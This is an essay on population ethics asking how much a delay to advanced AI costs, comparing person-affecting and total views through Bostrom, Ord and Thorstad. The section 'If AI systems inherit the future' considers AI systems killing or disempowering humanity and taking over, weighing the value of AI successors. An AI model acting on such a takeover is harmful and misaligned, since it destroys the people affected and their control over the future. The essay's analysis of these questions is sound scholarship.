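# Does delaying AI's benefits cost anything? Person-affecting and impersonal answers

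## What a delay changes, and for whom

If advanced artificial intelligence would give people much longer and healthier lives, slowing its development would delay that benefit. How much harm the delay does is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who exists and how many. Philosophers disagree about whether one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone in particular. Those who accept this possibility usually evaluate the future as a whole, and a few years are a very small part of it. Those who reject it consider the effect on each person, and some people will die during the delay. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should care far more about safety than speed, while one who counts only actual people has some reason to hurry.

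### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, although Gold (2026) reported the letter for CNN as a plea to slow down, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

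Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of the signatories, went further two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but he did not want them to stop training models. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided that researchers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits as one reason. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must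 Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answered that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that a pause in AI research should begin as soon as possible.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies to people who want AI development paused or banned, in particular Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human), everyone will die. Bostrom answers that everyone is already dying, and that without superintelligence, disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to risk an operation. The patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom also accepts some delay. Under many of the assumptions he tries, a short pause just before deployment is best.

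### Later, or never

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Amodei tells the story to explain why he feels the urgency of medical progress, and it also shows that a single delay can affect different people in two ways. Someone who caught the same disease ten years later would have received the cure even if it had come a little late. For that patient, a slower cure is a *delayed benefit*, one that still arrives, but later. For Amodei's father, the cure was a *forfeited benefit*, one that a particular person never receives because he or she dies before it comes.

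Delaying a technology is also different from never building it. If nobody ever builds advanced AI, everyone now alive misses out on whatever it would have given them, but if it comes five years late, only those who die in those five years do. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day describes a future in which superintelligence never comes, and it applies to a slowdown like Amodei's only while the slowdown lasts. Bostrom treats the two comparisons separately, first comparing launching with never launching, then launching now with launching later.

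A long delay can be hard to distinguish from a refusal, though. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, yet Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence built eventually, after a very long wait. An eighty-year wait might as well be permanent for a woman of sixty, while someone born in the next century may not have to wait at all. So there is no fixed number of years at which a delay becomes a refusal. It depends on whose life one has in mind, which is where person-affecting and impersonal views disagree.

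### Four terms

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Some philosophers think it consists of pleasant experience, others of satisfied desires, and others also include things like friendship, achievement and good character. The argument about delay is compatible with all of these views, because it assumes only that more years of healthy and enjoyable life are normally good for the person who has them.

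An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It does not cover what anyone ought to do. A person could accept that a world with early AI is better than a world with late AI and still hold that no company may gamble with other people's lives to get there, just as a surgeon may not operate on a patient without consent, even when the operation would help. The claim that delay makes the outcome worse belongs to axiology, and justifying a policy takes further premises.

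On an *impersonal view*, one outcome can be better or worse than another without being better or worse for anyone in particular. The best-known example is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them. On the total view, the world is better if a couple has a child who lives happily, even though nobody would have missed out if the couple had stayed childless.

A *person-affecting view* judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, and it doesn't count creating a happy person as an improvement in itself. A child's life matters once the child exists, but the chance to create a happy life is not a reason to do so. Such views differ over whom to count. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom uses the label for concern about people who already exist, whereas in his 2003 paper he also included people who will come to exist.

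### Early and Late

In the hypothetical outcome *Early*, AI makes very long and healthy lives possible in 2035. In *Late*, it does so in 2040. "Very long" could mean a life expectancy of around 1,400 years, which Bostrom gets by supposing that rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Everyone who lives in either outcome, apart from those who die before 2035, falls into one of five groups.

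| Group | Who is in it | What changes if Late happens instead of Early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People alive today who, in Late, die between 2035 and 2040 | They forfeit the long life |
| 2 | People alive today who are still alive in 2040 | They get the long life five years later |
| 3 | People born after today in both outcomes | Most get it later or notice no difference; a few die young and forfeit it |
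| 4 | People born only in Early | They never exist |
| 5 | People born only in Late | They exist, and would not have otherwise |

The comparison excludes people who die before 2035 because neither outcome helps them. The United Nations' yearly projections, reprinted in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), add up to about 548 million deaths from 2027 through 2034.

If the treatments hold a person's yearly risk of dying constant from then on, someone in group 2, who reaches 2040, can expect as many further years of life as they would have had in 2035. The delay still deprives them of five years of better health and exposes them to the risk of falling into group 1. Nobody can tell beforehand which group they will be in, but the risk of being in group 1 is much lower for a student than for a woman of eighty-five.

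Groups 4 and 5 exist only if a delay in technology changes who gets born, which is not obvious. Bostrom argues in a footnote to the 2003 paper that any action with a significant effect on the future is very likely to change which sperm fertilises which egg. People take different jobs, meet different partners, or conceive a month later, and so have different children. The United Nations projections imply about 676 million births from 2035 to 2039. If most of those children would be different people in the two outcomes, groups 4 and 5 would each outnumber group 1 within a few years.

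### How many people forfeit

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day closely matches demographic data. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a regularly updated Our World in Data page, give 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day, in a population of 8.2 billion. At today's rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, group 1 comes to about 310 million people over five years, or roughly one in twenty-six of those now living.

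The real number could be higher, because the world is ageing. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that by the mid-2030s 265 million people will be eighty or over, more than the number of infants. The yearly death projections in Statistics Times also rise, and they sum to about 381 million for 2035 to 2039. Two corrections lower this total. Some of the 381 million will be children born after 2026, who belong to group 3. Some people would also die in Early, for instance in accidents. At the mortality that Bostrom assumes for a world with rejuvenation medicine, around 30 million would die in five years. So 310 million is about the right size for group 1, though it is a round number to reason with, not a forecast or an upper limit.

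### What the example takes for granted

The largest assumption is that AI will deliver very long lives. The case for it in 2026 rests on forecasts and on arguments about what a sufficiently capable system could do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would put 2035 towards the end of his range. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that AI has recently made a leap in biology similar to its leap in writing code. He knows the systems well but also sells them, and progress on biological problems is still some distance from a treatment that works in patients. Even curing most major diseases would fall well short of stopping ageing. Bostrom's argument does extend to rejuvenation, but he largely assumes that superintelligence would achieve it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts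 AI's great potential more than he argues for it, and the complaint seems fair of this whole side of the debate. Anyone who doubts the assumption can scale the loss down. If AI has a one in ten chance of bringing long life by these dates, the expected number of forfeited lives is about 31 million.

A second assumption is that the treatments reach everyone, and at once. When discussing AI systems just short of human-level generality, Bostrom notes that new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then need more time to spread across the world, yet his model has mortality fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. But slow distribution would matter less to the comparison than it seems to. If the treatments take ten years to spread everywhere in both cases, a five-year delay makes them reach each place five years later, and each place still loses about as many people as die there in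 five years. If half the world could never afford the treatments, though, that half would lose nothing by the delay, and group 1 would be roughly half as large.

The example also assumes that nobody will ever be able to bring back the dead. If some later technology could restore people who died in 2037, they would get the benefit late, like everyone else, instead of missing it.

The comparison between Early and Late also leaves out the reason for delaying. Amodei and Lifland want more time because they think it would make a catastrophe less likely, but Early and Late as described carry the same risk. Holding the risk equal lets us assess any downsides of the delay before considering its advantages.

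The same analysis applies without lives of 1,400 years. Suppose that AI does nothing about ageing but yields a cure for cancer, in either 2035 or 2040. Cancer Research UK's *Projections to 2040 for worldwide cancer mortality* projects 16.3 million cancer deaths a year by 2040, if death rates hold steady and the population grows and ages as expected. Five years at that rate would mean about 80 million deaths, a slight overestimate because the yearly number will still be rising during that period. The same five groups appear, but group 1 is smaller and each of its members loses less, since a patient cured of cancer at seventy might gain fifteen years, whereas rejuvenation would have given them centuries.

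## The total view: a large loss that is a tiny share of the whole

On the total view, the roughly 310 million people who miss out on a long life because of a five-year delay account for almost none of the loss, because the total also includes the welfare of people who would exist only if civilisation developed sooner. If advanced technology eventually lets people settle other star systems, a delay means they settle them later, and the people who would have lived there in the meantime never exist. In the first three sections of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many lives that is.

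### Lives lost per second

Bostrom begins with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He cites an estimate that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could use one star to power a planet-sized computer running at 10⁴² operations a second. He also cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations a second, and he thinks that simulating a person's surroundings convincingly would take little additional computing power.

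A star that powers 10⁴² operations a second could run 10²⁵ simulated minds at once, so 10¹³ such stars could run 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ lives. A century is about three billion seconds, so Bostrom rounds the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Simulated people may turn out to be impossible, so Bostrom also makes an estimate without them. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological people, as he assumes, slightly more than live on Earth today, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay would then lose more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the world's present population. He also mentions a much higher figure, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, which another researcher derived from the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom declines to rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation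 could make good use of all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

If everything after the arrival of advanced AI, including space settlement, happens five years later in Late than in Early, then on the biological estimate the delay loses five years of life for each of 10²³ people, or 5 × 10²³ years in total. If the 310 million people in group 1 lose 1,400 years each, their total loss is about 430 billion years, roughly a trillionth as much. The first figure may be too high, since settlement could also have to wait for things that AI does not speed up.

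The estimate implies a loss of *value* only if three further premises hold. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption, since most people think typical lives are worth living even now. One person's welfare must count for as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one, and it must not count for less because the person lives later. Bostrom allows for some departure from the last two premises. For example, if part of a population's value lies in its diversity, extra people may add less and less of that part, but the loss is still vast as long as some other substantial part keeps growing with the number of people.

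### From speed to safety

Bostrom points out that bringing settlement forward by a single second would create more than 10¹³ lives even on the cautious estimate, which hardly any charity could match. Considered alone, this seems to be an argument for hurrying, but a civilisation can also fail to reach the stars at all. He calls this danger an *existential risk*, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible has to weigh the lives lost to delay against the risk that settlement never happens.

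A simple calculation shows how unequal these are. Suppose that, once it has spread through space, civilisation produces the same amount of value, *v*, every year for *T* years, until some fixed date when it ends. The total is *vT*. If a delay makes it start *d* years late, the total falls to *v*(*T* − *d*). The loss is *vd*, and as a share of the whole it is

*vd* / *vT* = *d* / *T*.

The value per year cancels out, so the share is the same whether the supercluster would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸.

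Now let *p* be the probability that an existential catastrophe prevents this future. Without the delay, the expected value is (1 − *p*)*vT*. If the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by an amount *r*, the expected value becomes (1 − *p* + *r*)*v*(*T* − *d*). The second quantity is larger when

*r* > (1 − *p*) × *d* / (*T* − *d*),

and when *d* is very small compared with *T*, the right-hand side is at most about *d*/*T*. A delay is therefore worthwhile on the total view if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than the share of the future that it uses up.

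Bostrom's best-known example follows from this rule, although he doesn't write the rule out. Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion, one per cent of it is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concludes that a standard utilitarian's first, second, third and fourth priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

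If *T* is one billion years, the five-year delay loses five billionths of the future. The same share of an eighty-year life is about thirteen seconds. The delay would make up for this loss if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in 200 million. The biological estimate is 10³⁰ lives over the whole billion years. The delay loses 5 × 10²¹ of them, while one percentage point of risk loses 10²⁸ in expectation, two million times as many.

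The loss from delay is therefore astronomical in absolute terms but a tiny share of the whole. Which figure matters depends on what the delay is compared with. Suppose a government could either delay AI for five years, with no effect on the risk, or leave AI alone and let a preventable famine happen. The absolute loss matters here, and on the total view the government should leave AI alone, because the delay loses far more lives than any famine could. Now suppose the delay lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. That reduction applies to the whole future, so it should be compared with the share of the future's value that the delay loses, and it is worth two thousand times as much.

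The calculation leaves open whether delaying AI would make people safer or add to the danger. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics together carried a one in ten thousand chance of existential catastrophe each year, and advanced AI would have ended that danger, then five more years without advanced AI would add about 0.05 percentage points of risk. The expected loss from that added risk is 100,000 times the loss from the delay itself. On the total view, the case for or against a slowdown therefore depends almost entirely on how it would change the risk of existential catastrophe.

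The conclusion doesn't depend on *T* being exactly a billion years, either. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that a typical species lasts about one million years, that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion, and that humanity could survive at least a thousand times longer than that if people moved to other stars. Even if *T* is one million years, a five-year delay loses only five millionths of the future, and reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a 10,000-year wait. The conclusion would fail if the future were much shorter than a million years, or if a catastrophe left most of the future's value intact.

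### When the end date moves too

The calculation assumes that civilisation ends on a fixed date, so a delay leaves less time. Ord examines what happens if that date moves. He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value humanity produces at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. If all progress happened a year sooner, the whole curve would slide a year to the left, while a delay would slide it to the right.

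Suppose first that something outside human control ends the story, such as the sun burning out or an asteroid striking the Earth. Moving progress forward by a year then removes one year at today's level of value and adds one at the final level. The gain is the difference between the two. A delay of *d* years reverses this, and loses

(final yearly value − present yearly value) × *d*.

If the future is far grander than the present, this is practically the same as Bostrom's loss, *vd*.

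Now suppose that progress itself brings about the end, as in Ord's example of a technology so destructive that humanity dies out soon after inventing it. If all progress happens a year sooner, so does the invention, and humanity loses a year at the present level without gaining another in return. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, because you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer. Conversely, putting the invention off for *d* years adds *d* years at the present level and takes nothing away, so the delay makes the future better.

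Several plausible endings belong to this second kind. People might exhaust their resources, destroy themselves in a war, or build a civilisation that slowly declines under its own bureaucracy. Ord stresses that he isn't arguing against progress, and he doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. He complains that defenders of progress rarely ask that question. He thinks economists have missed it because they often model a future that never ends, so there is always another year of benefits to bring forward.

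Ord's argument turns the loss from delay into a gain, but the gain is far smaller than the loss would be. If the end moves with progress, a five-year delay adds five years of a world like today's, or about 41 billion years of life at today's population. If the end is fixed, the delay loses 5 × 10²³ years of life on Bostrom's biological estimate, more than ten trillion times as much. Someone who gave the fixed date only a one in a million chance should still expect the delay to lose value. To expect a gain, someone would have to be almost certain that the end moves with progress, or think that the future will never be much larger than the present.

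Safety still matters more than speed in either case, because a short delay changes only a small part of the curve, while an existential catastrophe removes nearly all of it. Ord himself reaches this conclusion for a future that spends most of its time at a high, steady level. He calculates that if humanity lasts a million years, advancing progress by a year is about as valuable as raising the chance of surviving the near future by one part in a million, and he thinks raising that chance would be much easier.

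### Resources that keep, and galaxies that do not

Bostrom's estimate also treats the universe's resources as a flow, like starlight, that is lost when nobody uses it, so each year without settlers wastes a year's output. But much of what a civilisation needs can be stored, or stays in place until somebody collects it. If settlers live off a fixed stock of materials and fuel, those who start five years late can also finish five years late, having led about as many lives. The delay would then waste only the part of the stock that disappears during those five years.

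In a footnote, Ord suggests that each new place might supply a fixed set of resources instead of a continuing stream of value. He also mentions that an advanced civilisation might gather resources and leave them unused until much later, when it could get more out of the same energy. If it planned to wait billions of years anyway, a five-year delay in reaching those resources would hardly matter.

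Bostrom might answer that the supply of usable resources is shrinking. His paper opens with suns heating empty rooms and energy falling into black holes, and no later civilisation can recover that energy. The overall rate of loss is hard to estimate because it depends on which resources a future civilisation could use. One part of the loss is easier to calculate because it depends only on how the universe expands.

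The expansion of space is accelerating, so some distant galaxies are receding too quickly for anything leaving Earth today ever to reach them, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year the radius shrinks by about one light year, and about three galaxies become permanently unreachable.

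Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but it is only about one part in five billion of the reachable region each year. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of ten million years 0.2 per cent. The loss becomes large, at about 20 per cent, only with delays of around a billion years. These shares are nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from two per cent of the speed of light to the speed of light. Slower ships can reach fewer galaxies, but delay puts about the same fraction of them out of reach.

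A five-year delay therefore puts about fifteen galaxies out of reach, or one billionth of what is reachable. If the future is a stock, and expansion is the main way of losing it, the share lost is about a fifth of what Bostrom's method gives with *T* at one billion. If the future is a stream of value, the two losses add up to about six billionths. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects the idea that vanishing galaxies call for a "grand strategy of haste", because he thinks the relative loss is what matters. In the 2021 paper he makes Bostrom's argument with galaxies in place of years, saying that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of setting out at all by one part in five billion.

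Ord's figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. He says that some evidence casts doubt on this model, and that these limits might not hold if a very different one replaced it. If the expansion stopped accelerating, delay might not put any galaxies out of reach.

### If the danger never passes

When Bostrom sets one percentage point of risk against ten million years, he assumes that a civilisation that survives the coming dangers will then last for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what follows if the danger stays high. In the simplest version of his model, which he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, every century has the same value *v*, and in every century humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out. The chance of surviving the first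 century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries, each multiplied by the chance of surviving it, gives

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

The expected future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Thorstad quotes Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord believes this danger is temporary, but if every century carried the same risk, the formula would give an expected future of five centuries. This leaves out the part of the last century that people live through before the catastrophe. If the risk is spread evenly over time, including that part raises the average to about 550 years, of which five years is nearly 1 per cent.

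| Risk of extinction per century, if it never changes | Average length of the future | Share lost by a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | about 550 years | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 years | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 years | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 billion years | 0.0000005% |

In the first row, the loss comes from the 0.9 per cent chance that humanity dies out during the five-year delay and never gets the benefit. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies about five and a half years of delay instead of ten million, so a five-year slowdown that made AI one percentage point safer would be only just worthwhile. Bostrom's argument depends on a very low level of risk, as the last row shows. For the future to last a billion years on average at a constant level of risk, that risk can be no higher than one in ten million per century.

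Discounting future welfare has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the future counts as if it lasted about a hundred years, and a five-year delay loses nearly 5 per cent of its value. Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his conclusion about how large the waste is, but the share of value lost is much more sensitive to discounting. Ord, like most utilitarians, rejects this kind of discounting because he thinks people matter equally whenever they live. For them, the threat to Bostrom's argument is persistent danger.

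One reply to Thorstad is that future centuries could be worth far more than this one. A commenter on the forum version of his paper, *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suggests that even rough estimates of the energy available from the sun would put the long-run value of a century at more than a billion times today's. Thorstad does consider growth. If the value of a century rises with the square of its number, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about five million present centuries when the risk is 0.02 per cent, but only 4.5 when it is 20 per cent. The commenter objects that growth could be much faster than this.

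Faster growth would make the absolute loss astronomical again, but it wouldn't make the loss a small share of the whole. If humanity faces the same yearly danger before and after AI arrives, a five-year wait lowers the chance of enjoying all that comes next by 0.9 per cent, however good it is. The share becomes tiny only if the yearly danger falls.

Many people who worry about existential risk do expect it to fall. They think humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. Thorstad accepts that this could still justify giving safety great weight, provided that the period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, assumes a risk of 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period and 0.01 per cent afterwards.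 If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries at today's value. The same cut is worth three centuries if the period lasts twenty, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty, because humanity would then be unlikely to reach the safer period even if it survived this century.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he thinks their accounts lack detail. Better cooperation between countries, for example, would make governments care about everyone in the world instead of only their own citizens. Since several countries already contain at least a twentieth of humanity, he argues, this could make safety at most about twenty times as important to them, much less than the argument needs. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which societies spend more on safety as they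 grow richer, more seriously. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, while Thorstad points out that engineered diseases and rogue AI come from new technology.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for a delay to AI, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, perhaps by giving a single body enough control to manage every other danger. He mentions it in a footnote and says that it raises too many questions for the space he has. If the argument is right, delaying AI prolongs all the other dangers, but if AI is also the greatest danger of the period, rushing it could be fatal. A long future would then depend on AI arriving reasonably soon and in a safe form.

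Uncertainty about all this favours Bostrom more than one might expect. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that the danger will stay at one in six per century, and gives a 1 per cent chance to a future of a billion years. The average length of the future is then about ten million years, and the five-year delay loses one two-millionth of it. The loss is nearly 1 per cent only if one is almost certain that humanity will never become safe. Thorstad makes the weaker claim that the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported. Some people object to maximising expected value because it lets a 1 per cent chance of a vast future settle the matter, but Thorstad says that his argument is compatible with maximising it.

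A further criticism, from Thorstad (2023) in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, is that people calculating the value of safety confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in a particular period. Bostrom's percentage point comes off the chance that humanity *ever* fails. A safety measure that takes one point off this century's risk reduces that chance by less than a point if later centuries are dangerous too, because humanity could survive this century and still fail in a later one.

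Thorstad also argues that such calculations neglect how populations actually grow. Bostrom assumes that people will fill the room available to them. According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's work, demographers think it more likely that settlers would move on only once a planet was crowded and its best opportunities were gone. If settling each planet takes a thousand years, then in one model the case for reducing existential risk holds only if the risk of extinction is below about 0.145 per cent a century. The previous limit was almost ten times higher. Slow settlement also reduces the absolute loss from delay, because fewer people would be alive in the years that delay removes.

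### If AI systems inherit the future

In all these calculations, an existential catastrophe means the loss of everything that would have come after it. That is reasonable for an asteroid that destroys all complex life, but it may not fit a catastrophe caused by AI. If AI systems killed or permanently disempowered humanity, the systems would still exist. They might settle the same galaxies, and if they had conscious lives that went well, the total view would count those lives exactly as it counts human ones.

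Anyone who says that the loss is still astronomical therefore has to explain why the AI systems' lives would be worth less. A utilitarian can't answer that they wouldn't be human, since utilitarians have long held that a being's species doesn't affect how much its welfare matters. On this objection, an AI takeover would be more like one generation of humans dying and leaving the world to the next than like an asteroid strike. It would still be terrible for the people it killed, but there are only about eight billion of them, and the argument for accepting almost any delay depends on a loss of 10³⁰ lives or more.

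The objection changes the conclusion only if a future run by AI systems is expected to be almost as valuable as one that humans guide, or more valuable. Let *a* be the expected value of the AI-run future as a fraction of the value of the human-guided one. Preventing a takeover then saves 1 − *a* of the future's value. If *a* is 0.9, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point still justifies about a million years of delay. A five-year delay that reduced the risk by one point would do more harm than good only if *a* were greater than 0.9999995.

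But *a* could be above 1. The AI systems might be capable of more happiness than people, or might care more about the welfare of others. Preventing the takeover would then make the future worse, and the loss would be as astronomical as the one Bostrom wanted to avoid. Proponents of the objection say that nobody has good evidence either way, so a utilitarian should suspend judgement about the distant future and focus on the foreseeable effects of delay, above all those on people alive now.

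One reply is that the systems might not be conscious. A universe full of machines that felt nothing would contain no welfare, so a takeover would be as complete a loss as extinction by an asteroid. But functionalist theories of mind, which hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of, suggest that advanced AI could well be conscious. The question is unsettled, but a substantial chance of unconscious successors lowers *a*. If that chance were one in two, and conscious successors' lives were exactly as good as human ones, *a* would be 0.5.

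Another reply is that later generations will probably share many of our values, because people inherit much of what they care about from their parents and culture. An AI system that had seized control would have no comparable reason to want a world with much happiness in it, and its willingness to kill people to achieve its goals would be a bad sign. But developers train these systems on human writing, so their values wouldn't be random. And human values don't reliably aim at the greatest total welfare, as people's treatment of farm animals shows. The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence about what such systems would want, and there is little so far.

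Some people answer that humanity has a claim to continue, no matter what the machines would be like. People alive today want it to continue, they have obligations to their descendants, and an AI system that nobody has built yet has no wishes to frustrate. Whatever its merits, this answer abandons the total view, on which it makes no difference whether those who would enjoy a good life exist yet.

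The most persuasive reply is that if nobody knows what *a* is, there is a strong reason to find out before doing something irreversible. By Bostrom's own calculation, fifty years of research into machine consciousness and AI systems' goals would use up only one twenty-millionth of a billion-year future. If people then concluded that AI systems would live better lives than they do, they could still create those systems and give them most of the universe, whereas nobody would be left to correct the mistake if AI systems took over and their lives turned out to be no better. The reply's weakness is that it relies on people to act on what they learn. Those who control the future might refuse to share it whatever the research showed, and a delay that strengthened their control could then make the worse outcome permanent.

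## Whether later lives make up for lost ones: the total view and its impersonal rivals

With a five-year delay, the people in group 1 lose a total of about 430 billion years of life. On the total view this may be no loss, because other people may live those years instead. Philosophers call this implication *replaceability*, the idea that a new life with equal welfare can fully make up for a lost one.

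The idea that later lives make up for lost ones comes up in arguments about meat. In *Taking Life*, an extract from his book *Practical Ethics*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2011) quotes the essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". If nobody ate bacon, nobody would breed pigs, so the life of the next pig makes up for the death of this one. Singer thinks anyone who holds the total view has to accept this reasoning in principle. It treats living beings rather like jars, which can be broken without loss if their contents go into another jar. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure, unlike the contents of a jar, cannot exist apart from someone who feels it.

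### Ten billion places

Suppose that the Earth can support ten billion people at a time and is already full, and that a year of good life is worth the same whoever lives it. In Early, the 310 million members of group 1 survive, keep their places, and live about 434 billion more years in total. In Late, they die, and 310 million people who would not otherwise have existed take their places. The newcomers get the same treatments in 2040 and then face the same yearly risk of dying, so they can expect to live about as long as group 1 would have. Over 1,400 years, both worlds contain 14 trillion years of life, so the total view ranks them equally.

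The match isn't quite exact. If the newcomers arrive evenly over ten years, about 1.6 billion years of life are lost before all the places are filled. Everyone also waits five more years for better health. If the treatments make each year a tenth better, ten billion people lose the equivalent of five billion years by waiting. Together, these losses equal about 1.5 per cent of what group 1 loses. The grief caused by 310 million deaths also counts, but it fades within decades, while the lives last for centuries.

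The result depends on places being scarce. In many rich countries, couples have few children because they want few, and the death of a ninety-year-old does not lead anyone to have another child. If nobody takes the empty places, Late contains 434 billion fewer years of life than Early, and on the total view all of those years are a loss. So are the lives of any children that the members of group 1 would have had in their rejuvenated bodies.

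A growing population falls in between. Suppose there is room for twenty billion people, the population grows by 1 per cent a year, and group 1 would have had children at the same rate as everyone else. Late's population starts 3.1 per cent smaller than Early's and stays 3.1 per cent smaller while both grow, but it reaches any given size only about three years later. By the time both worlds are full, Late has had about 32 billion fewer years of life than Early, or 7 per cent of the years that group 1 loses.

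On the total view, people are also replaceable in Bostrom's picture of space settlement. At 1 per cent annual growth, ten billion people would become his 10²³ in about 3,000 years, but the Virgo Supercluster is roughly a hundred million light years across, so the speed of the ships would limit how fast people could settle it. It would fill up just as fast without group 1. Someone who accepts both Bostrom's picture and the total view therefore has almost no reason to care whether the people in group 1 live to see it.

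### The separateness of persons

Many people think this conclusion is a reason to reject the total view. A woman who dies in 2037 gains nothing when someone else takes her place. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Putting up with the dentist now to avoid worse pain later is sensible because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as though everyone in it were one person. Robert Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that someone who is sacrificed for others has only one life and gets nothing in return that outweighs the sacrifice.

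Utilitarians reply that everyone in need has only one life, and that a ban on uncompensated sacrifices would rule out taxing the rich to help the poor. This is a good answer when two people both need help, but it is weaker for replacement, because the newcomer would not have needed anything if nobody had created him.

Richard Yetter Chappell offers a different reply in *Value Receptacles*. He imagines Connie, a consequentialist who has enough antidote to save one of two poisoned people. She feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that her indifference is a moral mistake but denies that utilitarianism requires it. A utilitarian can believe that each person's happiness is a separate good, and so feel torn between the two and regret the death of the one she couldn't save. New lives could then outweigh the deaths in group 1 without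 cancelling them. However, this changes only how a utilitarian should feel about the deaths. Early and Late are still equally good on this view, which is what the critics object to.

Chappell also suggests that a utilitarian could treat death as bad both because it prevents good years and because it cuts short a person's plans and projects. This would change the ranking. If the second reason made each death count for an extra twenty good years, the 310 million additional deaths would make Late worse by 6.2 billion years, even if newcomers took the place of everyone who died.

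Singer argued that people aren't replaceable because they want to go on living, and creating and satisfying a new desire doesn't make up for thwarting an old one, just as nobody makes himself thirsty because there is plenty of water. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, replies that if satisfying a new desire only made up for creating it, no life could be worth living. He thinks that if a utilitarian's reasons are impersonal, people are replaceable whether the aim is to maximise pleasure or satisfied desires.

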